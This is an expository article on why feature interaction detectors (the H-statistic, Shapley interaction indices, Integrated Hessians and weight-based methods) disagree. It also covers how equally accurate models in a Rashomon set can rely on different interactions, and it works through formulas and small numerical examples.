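# Why interaction detectors disagree, and why equally accurate models rely on different feature interactions

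## Feature interactions, the scores that rank them, and sets of equally accurate models

A predictive model takes in features, such as the size and location of a house, and returns a prediction, such as its price. Two features interact in a model when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. Statisticians have tested data for interactions since the 1920s. Machine learning researchers now use interaction detectors, scores that rank the pairs of features in a trained model by how strongly they interact.

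The rankings can conflict for two reasons. Different detectors can order the pairs of one model differently. Equally accurate models can also contain different interactions, so applying the same detector to each model can produce different rankings.

### Interaction as a departure from additivity

The smallest case is a model with two features that take two values each. Molnar, in *Feature Interaction*, a textbook chapter, uses invented house prices:

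| Location | Size | Price without interaction | Price with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | big | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| good | small | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| bad | big | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| bad | small | 150,000 | 150,000 |

Without the interaction, a big house costs 100,000 more than a small one in either location, and a good location adds 50,000 to the price of either size. Adding whichever of these effects apply to a base of 150,000 gives all four prices exactly. The last column differs only in the price of a big house in a good location. A big house now costs 200,000 more than a small one in a good location but only 100,000 more in a bad one, so no sum of a size effect and a location effect can reproduce all four prices. Reproducing them requires an extra term, called the interaction, which adds 100,000 when a house is both big and in a good location. The effects of size alone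 and location alone are called main effects.

Interaction is easy to confuse with curvature. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) gives a table in which the prediction drops by 10 as the first feature goes from 1 to 2, and by another 20 as it goes from 2 to 3. This effect is nonlinear, but raising the second feature adds 20 in every row, so the table is additive and has no interaction. A model can also consist entirely of interaction. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the "exclusive or" (XOR) function. If two fair coins are tossed, for example, the target is 1 when exactly one of them lands heads. The two coins together determine the target, but knowing only one doesn't help predict it.

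For a model with many features, Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, give a general definition. Features $x_j$ and $x_k$ do not interact in a model $F$ if

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = g(\mathbf{x}_{-j}) + h(\mathbf{x}_{-k}),$$

where $g$ may use every feature except $x_j$, and $h$ every feature except $x_k$. If no such split exists, the pair interacts. The definition extends to larger groups. In the function $x_1x_2 + \sin(x_2+x_3+x_4)$, an example from Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, the first term makes a pair interact and the second a group of three. A group of three can interact in this sense only if every pair inside it does too, so a detector that reports the pair $x_3$ and $x_4$ here has made no error, although the function has no term for those two alone.

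### Functional decomposition and partial dependence

The house-price sum generalises to what statisticians call a functional decomposition:

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k) + \dots$$

The model can be written as the sum of a constant, a main effect for each feature, a term for each pair, and higher-order terms for groups of three or more features. With $p$ features there are $2^p$ terms, though many may be zero. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which finds the term for a group of features by averaging the model over all the features outside the group, then subtracting the terms of every smaller subset of the group, including the constant. When the features are independent, the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the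 prediction, so each term has a well-defined share.

The recipe does not specify how to "average over the other features". An analyst can set those features to one baseline value each, let them vary as they do in the data as a whole, or let them vary only as they do among cases that share the chosen values. Each choice yields a different decomposition of the same model. In the house-price example, if the baseline is the small house in a bad location, the interaction term for a big house in a good location is 100,000. If the analyst instead averages over the four houses with equal weight, the constant is 250,000, the size effect is plus or minus 75,000, the location effect is plus or minus 50,000, and the interaction term is plus or minus 25,000 for every house. Both versions return the same four prices. The size of an interaction therefore depends on the averaging convention, even before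 anyone has picked a detector.

Partial dependence is the average prediction when chosen features are fixed and the others keep their distribution in the data. For a pair, over $N$ rows of data, it is

$$\hat F_{jk}(a,b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x_j=a,\; x_k=b,\; \mathbf{x}_{i\setminus jk}).$$

In an insurance model, for example, the analyst gives every row the same vehicle age and brand, leaves the other features unchanged, runs the model and averages the predictions. Repeating this over a grid of ages and brands gives a surface. If age and brand do not interact in the model, the surface is the sum of a curve for age and a curve for brand, up to a constant. Molnar points out that this method has a problem when features are strongly correlated, because many of the edited rows then describe cases that hardly ever occur, such as a one-room house of 300 square metres, and the average includes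 the model's predictions for them.

### Why people rank interactions

A model with $p$ features has $p(p-1)/2$ pairs of features, or 1,225 when $p = 50$. Each pair has its own surface, and 1,225 are too many to study, so analysts want a short list of pairs.

Some people look for interactions to audit a model. Tsang and colleagues mention doctors who would like to compare the interactions in a risk model with those already in the medical literature. Others want to build a simpler model. Gao and Sun describe insurers who price policies with an additive tariff, use a flexible model to look for interactions, and then add a few, such as vehicle age with brand, to the tariff as explicit terms. The number of terms matters more when each one takes a lot of computation. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) fits a small neural network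 for each term and uses a detector to avoid training hundreds of them. Scientists want hypotheses, and Tsang and colleagues give the example of physicists looking for joint factors that point to new elementary particles.

An audit concerns the model itself, while a scientific hypothesis concerns the process that generated the data, for which the model is only a proxy. Friedman and Popescu warned that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that the true relationship lacks, especially when features are strongly correlated. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every row of the data, then $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$ give identical predictions, so no measure of accuracy on that data can distinguish them, even though only $x_1x_2$ contains an interaction.

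### Four families of detector

Friedman and Popescu's *H-statistic* measures the share of variation in two features' joint partial-dependence surface that their individual partial-dependence curves do not explain. It is zero when the features do not interact. Computing it for one pair takes up to $2n^2$ predictions for $n$ rows of data, according to Molnar, or two million for 1,000 rows.

*Shapley interaction indices* come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the payout. For a pair, an index takes the change in the prediction from adding both features, subtracts the changes from adding each one separately, and averages the result over the sets of other features that may already be present. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of latitude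 and longitude, which only together give an exact location. Researchers have proposed several indices, which differ in how they handle the joint contributions of larger groups. All of them depend on what replaces an absent feature. Exact computation becomes impractical as the number of features grows, except for special model types. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg and colleagues, 2019) presents a fast method for models made of decision trees.

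*Hessian-based scores* use the Hessian, the matrix of a function's second derivatives. Its entry for two different features measures how the slope along one changes as the other changes. The simplest score is that entry at a single input. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) presents Integrated Hessians, which accumulates the entry along the path from a baseline input to the input of interest. *H-Sets* (2026) uses Hessians to detect interacting groups of pixels in image classifiers.

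*Weight-based detectors* score interactions from a model's weights, without using its predictions. Neural Interaction Detection (NID), developed by Tsang and colleagues, uses the fact that features in a neural network can interact only where their paths meet at a common hidden unit. It gives a pair a high score when both features have large weights into the same unit of the first hidden layer and that unit is strongly connected to the output.

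| Family | What the analyst needs | What one score describes |
|---|---|---|
| H-statistic | predictions, and a sample of data | the whole model |
| Shapley interaction indices | predictions with some features absent; tree structure for the fast exact method | one prediction |
| Hessian-based scores | second derivatives of the model | one prediction |
| Weight-based detectors | the learned weights of a feedforward network | the whole model |

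Analysts often rank interactions for the whole model by averaging the scores for single predictions over many cases. Muschalik and colleagues' software supports this.

Some of these scores work only on certain kinds of network. A network that uses the popular ReLU function, which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise, computes a function made of flat pieces joined at edges. The second derivatives of this function are zero wherever they exist, so a Hessian-based score detects no interactions. Janizek and colleagues avoid this by replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation after training, but their score then describes a slightly different function from the one that made the predictions. NID does not apply to networks with convolutions or self-attention, which rules out most modern image and language models.

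These scores have no natural cutoff. Gao and Sun note that models pick up noise along with real patterns, so almost every pair shows a little interaction, even when the training data contain none. Users often keep only the top $k$ pairs, so a disagreement near position $k$ changes which terms enter an insurer's tariff or which hypotheses a laboratory follows up.

### One model under several detectors

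When two detectors disagree about the same model, the disagreement must come from their definitions of interaction or from errors in estimating them. Janizek and colleagues give an example with a neural network that represents XOR. The network's output is flat around each of the four possible inputs, so the Hessian is zero there, and a score based on the Hessian at the input shows no interaction. Integrated Hessians uses derivatives along the path from the baseline to the input, where the output does change, and correctly shows a strong negative interaction when both features are on. The two scores use the same derivatives and differ only in where they are evaluated.

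Both calculations can be correct despite a conflict like this, since each may accurately measure a different quantity. Oh (2026) points out in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that even when two explanation methods agree, both may misdescribe the model.

### Several equally accurate models under one detector

The interactions found can also vary when the detector stays the same but the model changes. The starting point for this problem is Breiman (2001), who took the name "Rashomon Effect" from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give very different accounts of the same crime. His hypothetical example is choosing the best regression with five variables out of 30. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman wrote out three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He had also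 trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, changing only the random initial weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Breiman was concerned with which variables matter, and he described the effect without defining a set of models to study. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, supplied the formal version. Given a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a loss $L$ that measures prediction error on a random case $Z$, and a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$, the Rashomon set is

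$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f,Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}},Z) + \epsilon \}.$$

The set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the reference model. The reference need not be the best model available. Fisher and colleagues suggest it could be a flowchart that a hospital already uses to predict injury severity. They report the lowest and highest importance a feature has across all models in the set, rather than a single value.

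The analyst chooses both $\epsilon$ and $\mathcal{F}$, and both affect the result. A larger tolerance can only widen the range. The set contains only good models from $\mathcal{F}$, and the choice of $\mathcal{F}$ matters at least as much as the tolerance. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares a Rashomon set from a single class of decision trees with a set of good models from several classes, including neural networks and boosted trees. On one task, most models in the single-class set gave one feature an importance near zero or near one, while the importances in the mixed set clustered between 0.25 and 0.6.

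What an analyst can learn about the data from a set of equally accurate models is open to dispute. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that when many models are equally good, an analyst cannot determine which one generated the data. The 2018 paper, which she co-authored, offers a more hopeful view. Even if the true process lies outside the model class, some well-performing model may rely on a feature to the same degree as that process, and then the range of reliance across the set includes the true value. This would still not identify the process, and an analyst cannot check from accuracy alone whether such a model exists.

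Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the idea from single features to interactions in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, where they report the range of a pair's interaction score across the set. Their opening example is the quadratic formula, whose plus and minus versions both solve the equation exactly but combine the coefficients differently. The example is not quite fair, because the two versions return different roots and are equally accurate only if either root is acceptable. Their other example, which is closer to practice, compares a linear model that has no interactions with a neural network that has them and performs just as well.

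Few researchers have followed up on interactions so far. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers on equally good models that behave differently, about 35% of which dealt with conflicting predictions. The researchers list feature interactions among the differences between models that have received limited attention, and cite only one work on them, by Li and colleagues.

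## Which parts of a model each score counts

Fumagalli and colleagues attribute disagreements between detectors about the same model to the choices behind each score. The analyst chooses whether to explain one prediction, the variance of the predictions, or the loss. They also choose what replaces features treated as absent, and how much of the higher-order terms to credit to a pair. Most published scores correspond to a combination of these choices.

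### One prediction, the variance of predictions, or the loss

The framework treats a set $S$ of features as present and the rest as absent. It keeps the values of the present features, replaces those of the absent ones, and averages the resulting predictions to get $F_S(\mathbf{x})$. A cooperative game then assigns a value $v(S)$ to every set of features.

| Game | Value of a set $S$ | What the analyst explains |
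|---|---|---|
| local | $F_S(\mathbf{x})$ | the prediction for one case $\mathbf{x}$ |
| sensitivity | $\mathrm{Var}[F_S(\mathbf{X})]$ | how much predictions vary across cases |
| risk | $-\mathbb{E}[L(F_S(\mathbf{X}),Y)]$ | how well predictions match the outcome $Y$ |

In a model with two features, the interaction is what the pair adds beyond the separate contributions:

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

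The games can give the same interaction different signs. Suppose the outcome is exactly $x_1+x_2$, but a model has learned $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$. The features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and absent features take their mean. In the local game the interaction is $x_1x_2$, which is 1 for the case $(1,1)$, $-1$ for $(1,-1)$ and 0 for $(0,3)$. In the sensitivity game it is 1, the variance of $x_1x_2$. In the risk game with squared error it is $-1$. The expected error is 2 with no features and 1 with either feature alone, so it would fall to 0 with both if their reductions added up, but it stays at 1.

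Averaging the local scores over many cases gives zero in this example because positive and negative values cancel. Ranking pairs for the whole model therefore requires taking absolute values or squares before averaging, and the choice between them can also change the ranking.

### What replaces an absent feature

The averaging convention changed the size of an interaction in the house-price example. When features are correlated, it can also determine whether there is an interaction at all. The three conventions are baseline filling-in, which uses fixed values; marginal filling-in, which draws from the whole dataset; and conditional filling-in, which draws only from cases that share the present features' values.

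Fumagalli and colleagues compare the three on a linear model, $F = \beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$, whose features follow a normal distribution with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$, variances $\sigma_1^2,\sigma_2^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{12}$. The model is additive, so by Friedman and Popescu's definition it has no interaction. Baseline and marginal filling-in both give an interaction term of exactly zero. Conditional filling-in gives

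$$f_{12}(\mathbf{x}) = -\frac{\beta_2\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2}(x_1-\mu_1) - \frac{\beta_1\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_2^2}(x_2-\mu_2),$$

which is zero for every case only if the features are uncorrelated or the model ignores both.

For example, take coefficients of 1, means of 0, variances of 1, a correlation of 0.5, and a case where $x_1=x_2=1$. Knowing that $x_1=1$ raises the expected value of $x_2$ from 0 to 0.5, so the average prediction given $x_1$ alone is 1.5. By symmetry, it is also 1.5 given $x_2$ alone. The prediction given both is 2, so the interaction is $2-1.5-1.5+0=-1$. It is negative because each feature carries information about the other in the data, even though the model only adds them.

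The same calculation for a model that multiplies the features, $F=x_1x_2$, gives a different answer under each convention:

| Filling-in | Interaction in $x_1+x_2$ | Interaction in $x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| baseline (the mean) | 0 | 1 |
| marginal | 0 | 1.5 |
| conditional | −1 | 0.5 |

Under conditional filling-in, the additive model has a larger interaction in absolute size than the product model. Correlation also affects the product's marginal score, which includes an extra 0.5, the covariance of the features. This shift appears only when the model contains a real interaction. More generally, if a model splits in the way Friedman and Popescu's definition requires, baseline and marginal filling-in give the pair a score of zero whatever the correlations.

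Baseline scores depend instead on the baseline chosen. For $x_1x_2$ the interaction is $(x_1-b_1)(x_2-b_2)$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the baseline values. For the case $(1,1)$, this is 1 with a baseline of $(0,0)$, 4 with $(-1,-1)$, and 0 with any baseline where $b_1=1$ or $b_2=1$. Fumagalli and colleagues show that averaging over baselines drawn from the data turns the baseline term into the marginal term, so an analyst who can't justify a single baseline can average over many.

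Marginal filling-in, like partial dependence, uses predictions for unrealistic cases, so two models that agree on every realistic input can get different scores, as Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023) point out in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*. Conditional filling-in avoids such cases, but it can credit a feature that the model ignores. Fumagalli and colleagues demonstrate this with the model $2x_1+2x_2+2x_3$ and four features whose pairwise correlations are 0.9. For the case with every feature equal to 1, the average prediction is 5.6 given $x_1$ alone and 5.4 given $x_4$ alone, although $x_4$ does not appear in the model. Under marginal filling-in, the averages are 2 and 0.

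The choice depends on whether the analyst is studying the model or the data. Conditional filling-in is hard to defend for finding interactions in a model, because it reports interactions in models that have none. It makes more sense for someone who wants to know which features carry overlapping information. Users may make this choice without realising it. Fumagalli and colleagues note that the fast Shapley method for decision trees approximates the conditional distribution from the structure of the trees, and that this approximation can have serious drawbacks.

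When features are independent, marginal and conditional filling-in give the same result. If the model is also multilinear, meaning it contains products of different features but no powers or curves, filling in the means gives that result too. The examples below use independent features and multilinear models where possible, so that the remaining differences between scores come only from how they treat higher-order terms.

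### Pure and full interactions

In a model with more than two features, the formula for a pair's interaction leaves open whether the other features are present. Let $T$ be a set of other features that are. The discrete derivative for the pair $i$ and $j$ is

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T).$$

It measures how much the effect of adding $i$ changes once $j$ is present. A second quantity, the Möbius term, isolates what a group of features contributes beyond all of its subgroups:

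$$m(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

For a pair this is the discrete derivative with every other feature absent. In the local game, $m(S)$ is simply the term $f_S$ of the functional decomposition, evaluated at the case in question. The two quantities are linked by

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = \sum_{U\subseteq T} m(U\cup\{i,j\}),$$

so each feature that joins $T$ brings in the higher-order terms it completes.

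A pure interaction is $\Delta_{ij}(\emptyset)$, the pair's own term. A full interaction is $\Delta_{ij}$ with all the other features present, the sum of every term that contains the pair. Fumagalli and colleagues use the function $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ with independent features of mean 0. At $(1,1,1)$ the pure interaction of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1, from $x_1x_2$. The full interaction is 2, because it also includes $x_1x_2x_3$.

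Pure and full interactions can even have opposite signs. Suppose three people vote on a motion, which passes, with value $1$, if at least two say yes. Each yes represents a feature that is present. If the third person votes no, neither of the other two can pass the motion alone, but together they can, so their interaction is $+1$. If the third person votes yes, either of the others is enough and the second yes adds nothing, so their interaction is $-1$. Every pair therefore has a pure interaction of $+1$ and a full interaction of $-1$. The difference is the Möbius term for the whole group, $-2$.

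The filling-in rule also determines which terms count as higher-order, because it can split one product in a model's formula into more than one term of the decomposition. With a baseline of zero, $x_1x_2x_3$ is one three-feature term, and no pair has a pure interaction. If an absent $x_3$ takes the value 2 instead, the model computes $2x_1x_2$ when $x_3$ is absent, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a pure interaction.

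The H-statistic is a pure score. With independent features, its numerator is the variance of the pair's own term, which is the pure interaction in the sensitivity game under marginal filling-in. Its denominator is the variance of the joint surface. The statistic gives $x_1x_2x_3$ no weight if the features are independent with mean 0, because averaging over $x_3$ makes the product zero. The full counterpart is Hooker's superset measure, which sums the variances of all the terms that contain the pair.

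When features are correlated, the H-statistic and the sensitivity game no longer match. For the additive model $x_1+x_2$ with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the sum is 3, so the sensitivity game under marginal filling-in gives the pair a score of $3-1-1=1$. This score is twice the covariance and doesn't reflect any interaction. The H-statistic is zero because it subtracts the two partial-dependence curves from the surface before taking a variance, which leaves nothing in this model.

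### Three ways to share out a higher-order term

A pure score leaves out higher-order terms, while a full score counts a three-feature term three times, once for each pair in it. Shapley interaction indices instead give each pair a share of the term, which is why Fumagalli and colleagues call them partial.

The indices share several axioms. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the games' scores. Symmetry means that interchangeable features get equal scores, and the dummy axiom means that a feature that never affects the value of a set gets no interaction score. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) explains that any index satisfying these axioms is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, with weights that depend only on how many features are in $T$.

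The fourth axiom, efficiency, requires the scores for single features to add up to $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$, where $D$ is the set of all features. The Shapley value is the only score for single features that meets all four axioms. For pairs, many scores meet the same four axioms, and each index below comes from a different extra requirement. The number of features is $d$.

The *Shapley interaction index*, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, replaces efficiency with a recursive axiom. The score of $i$ and $j$ must equal the Shapley value of $i$ in a game where $j$ is always present, minus its Shapley value in a game where $j$ is always absent. Requiring the single-feature scores to be Shapley values then determines every pair:

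$$\sum_{T\subseteq D\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(T).$$

The *Shapley-Taylor index* of Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, keeps efficiency and adds an interaction distribution axiom. The analyst first chooses the largest group to score, which is two for an index of pairs. If a game consists of one interaction among a group of features, smaller subsets than this maximum must get none of it. In a second-order index, single features keep only their own terms, and everything of order three or more goes to pairs:

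$$\frac{2}{d}\sum_{T\subseteq D\setminus\{i,j\}} \binom{d-1}{|T|}^{-1}\Delta_{ij}(T).$$

*Faith-Shap*, by Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *FAITH-SHAP*, also keeps efficiency but starts from the idea of approximation. The sum of the scores of all the single features and pairs inside a set should come as close as possible to the value of that set. The index solves a weighted least-squares problem over all sets, with an exact match for the empty set and the full set. If the analyst allows only single-feature scores, the solution is the Shapley value. Among all indices that come from such a regression, only Faith-Shap satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency together. For pairs it works out as

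$$6\sum_{T\subseteq D\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{(|T|+1)!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{(d+1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(T).$$

The formulas can be compared by supposing that each of the other features is present with probability $p$, independently of the rest. Each index then averages the expected discrete derivative over $p$ from 0 to 1, but with different weights. The Shapley interaction index weights every $p$ equally. Shapley-Taylor uses the weight $2(1-p)$, which favours contexts with few features present, and Faith-Shap uses $6p(1-p)$, which favours contexts with about half of them present.

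A term in $t$ features affects the pair's discrete derivative only when the other $t-2$ features are all present, which happens with probability $p^{t-2}$. Averaging this probability gives the share of the term that goes to each pair inside it:

| Score | Share of a term in $t$ features | $t=2$ | $t=3$ | $t=4$ | $t=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pure | 0 for $t>2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| second-order Shapley-Taylor | $2/(t(t-1))$ | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/45 |
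| second-order Faith-Shap | $6/(t(t+1))$ | 1 | 1/2 | 3/10 | 3/55 |
| Shapley interaction index | $1/(t-1)$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| full | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Because of these different shares, the scores can rank the same pairs differently. A pair that has no term of its own but belongs to a three-feature term worth $c$ ranks above a pair whose only term is worth 1 when $c$ exceeds 1 under the full score, 2 under Faith-Shap or the Shapley interaction index, and 3 under Shapley-Taylor. Under the pure score, it never ranks higher, however large $c$ is.

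The scores also differ in how much computation they take. Once the filling-in rule has fixed the value of each set, a pure or full interaction needs the values of four sets for each pair, while an exact Shapley-type score needs the values of all $2^d$ sets.

All five scores agree if the model has no terms above pairs. More generally, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that if a model contains interactions of at most $n$ features, then Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and their own *n-Shapley Values*, computed up to order $n$, exactly recover its terms. These terms still depend on the filling-in rule, which defines the decomposition. Flexible models often contain higher-order interactions. For example, Bordt and von Luxburg found very high-order interactions in a random forest they trained to predict income.

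When a model has interactions among three or more features, a score without separate terms for them includes their effects in its lower-order terms. Ordinary Shapley values do this even with pairwise interactions, as an example from Hiabu and colleagues shows. The model is $x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$, and its features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. For a case with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-0.7$, the Shapley value of $x_1$ under marginal filling-in is zero, because its main effect of $0.4$ and its half of the interaction, $-0.4$, cancel. Pairwise scores avoid this cancellation, but terms of order three and above can still cancel within them.

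### Arguments over the three indices

Dhamdhere and colleagues object to the Shapley interaction index because it inflates interactions. Their example has three binary features, each with a main effect of 1, and a three-way product with coefficient $c$. When all three features are present, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair $c/3$, for a total of $c$. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair $c/2$, for a total of $3c/2$. For a product of $t$ features, its pair scores add up to $t/2$ times the product's contribution.

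An analyst can restore the correct total by subtracting half of each of a feature's pair scores from its Shapley value and treating the remainder as its main effect. In the example, however, the main effect then becomes $1-c/6$, which is negative when $c$ exceeds 6, although each feature's own term is still 1. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print $1-c/3$, but their formula gives $1-c/6$.)

For a product of three features, Faith-Shap's pair scores are also $1/2$ each, or $3/2$ in total. It meets the efficiency axiom by giving each single feature a score of $-1/6$, which brings the total down to 1. It too assigns main effects to a function that has none when the baseline is zero. The justification is that a second-order score has no three-way term, and these numbers fit the values of all the feature sets better.

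Tsai and colleagues give a counterexample to Shapley-Taylor in which up to eleven people work on a task. One person alone produces nothing. A team of two or more produces one unit per member, minus 0.1 for each pair in the team, because some pairs do not cooperate. Tsai and colleagues argue that the score of a pair should be close to $-0.1$. Faith-Shap gives $-0.091$, the Shapley interaction index gives 0, and Shapley-Taylor gives $+0.1$, which suggests that people work better in pairs.

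This happens because the discrete derivative for a pair of people depends on how many others are present. With nobody else present, adding both people raises output from 0 to 1.9, and neither could have produced anything alone, so the interaction is $+1.9$. It is $-1.1$ with one other person present and $-0.1$ with two or more. Shapley-Taylor puts the most weight on small teams, so it picks up more of the initial jump. This is a fault if the analyst cares about how people work in teams of ordinary size, but the jump is the main thing to report if the question is who is needed to get the task started.

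The indices disagree in the same way about the three-person vote. Shapley-Taylor gives every pair $1/3$ and every single voter 0, and Dhamdhere and colleagues conclude that majority voting is all about interaction. They find it strange that the Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0. Faith-Shap also gives every pair 0, and it gives each voter $1/3$, as if the vote were additive. For each pair, all three indices combine the same two numbers, $+1$ when the third person votes no and $-1$ when that person votes yes. An average of zero is a fair summary of these equal and opposite effects, but it doesn't mean there is no interaction.

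### Scores built from derivatives

The mixed second derivative of a model with respect to $x_i$ and $x_j$ is zero for every term that doesn't contain both features, so a raw Hessian score counts the same terms as a full interaction. But it measures a rate of change rather than an amount, so it depends on the features' units. It also reflects only the model's behavior very close to one input. Shapley-type scores under baseline filling-in instead compare the model's predictions at points that combine feature values from the case and the baseline. These points may be far apart, and the scores don't use the model's slope at any of them.

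Integrated Hessians is a compromise between the two. It builds on Integrated Gradients, a method that scores a single feature by adding up the model's slope along the straight line from a baseline $\mathbf{x}'$ to the input $\mathbf{x}$. The resulting score is itself a function of the input, so Janizek and colleagues apply the method to it again. For two different features this gives

$$\Gamma_{ij}(\mathbf{x}) = (x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 F(\mathbf{x}'+\alpha\beta(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}'))}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

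A similar formula scores a feature paired with itself, and Janizek and colleagues interpret this score as the feature's main effect. The scores for all ordered pairs, including these self-pairs, add up to $F(\mathbf{x})-F(\mathbf{x}')$.

For a product of $t$ different features and a baseline of zero, the mixed derivative at the point $\alpha\beta\mathbf{x}$ is $(\alpha\beta)^{t-2}$ times the product of the other features. The extra factor of $\alpha\beta$ in the formula raises the power to $t-1$. The integrals of $\alpha^{t-1}$ and $\beta^{t-1}$ from 0 to 1 are each $1/t$, so each ordered pair gets $1/t^2$ of the product. There are $t^2$ ordered pairs, counting the self-pairs, so the shares add up to 1.

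Integrated Hessians therefore gives $x_1x_2$ a score of $1/4$ in each order, or $1/2$ if the analyst combines the two. The other half goes to the self-pairs, as if $x_1$ and $x_2$ each had a main effect. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, argue that when a function consists only of an interaction between two features, a method should assign its whole value to that pair. Integrated Hessians does not do this. Fumagalli and colleagues classify it as a partial score that counts the pair's own term in full, but the weights in their derivation give $1/4$ for $x_1x_2$.

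Integrated Hessians' shares also depend on the powers in a product. For $x_1^{m_1}x_2^{m_2}\cdots$, each ordered pair gets $m_im_j/(m_1+m_2+\dots)^2$. At the input $(1,1)$, both $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^9x_2$ equal 1, and with a baseline of zero every score in the table above is the same for both. Integrated Hessians gives the ordered pair $0.25$ in the first function and $0.09$ in the second, where most of the credit goes to $x_1$ alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, under natural continuity conditions, the way a gradient-based method divides such products determines its scores for all analytic functions (those that a power series can represent).

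### Why derivatives miss interactions in ReLU networks

Derivatives have a different problem with ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. For example, the graph of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ consists of two flat pieces that meet in a crease along the line $x_1+x_2=0$. The function isn't additive, because its values at the corners of the square from $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$ are 0, 0, 0 and 2, which makes the discrete derivative across the square $2-0-0+0=2$ rather than 0. The interaction is entirely in the crease, and derivatives evaluated at sampled points miss it because those points almost never fall there.

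The smooth replacement that Janizek and colleagues use is called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right).$$

Here $\beta$ controls the sharpness of the bend and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the integral. The second derivative of softplus is a bump centred on $z=0$. A larger $\beta$ makes the bump higher and narrower, but its area is always 1, so smoothing spreads out the bend without removing any of it.

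A larger $\beta$ keeps the smoothed network closer to the original, but it also makes the bump easier to miss when a computer approximates the integral with a limited number of points. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of points needed for a given precision, and the bound grows with $\beta^2$.

Even with smoothing, Integrated Hessians can disagree with scores that compare corners. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, suppose the baseline is $(2,-1)$ and the input is $(-1,2)$. On the straight line between them, $x_1+x_2$ is always 1, so the line never meets the crease, and Integrated Hessians gives a score close to zero when $\beta$ is large. The discrete derivative also uses the other two corners, $(-1,-1)$ and $(2,2)$, where the function equals 0 and 4, so its value is $1-0-4+1=-2$.

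### Whether there should be one score

Fumagalli and colleagues offer a guide to choosing a method for a given purpose, without naming one as best. The choice depends on whether practitioners want to explain one case or the whole model, and whether they want to study a single feature, the joint effect of a group or an interaction. It also depends on how much the feature distribution and higher-order interactions should influence the result. On this view, detectors that rank pairs differently do not conflict, because they measure different things. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn likewise conclude that different sets of criteria lead to different methods, so researchers should state their goals explicitly.

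Some of these questions match practical needs. An insurer who wants to add a table for vehicle age and brand to a tariff needs the part of the prediction that depends only on those two features, which is a pure interaction under marginal filling-in. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses two features together, with or without other features, needs all the terms that contain both. A doctor explaining one patient's risk score needs the local game.

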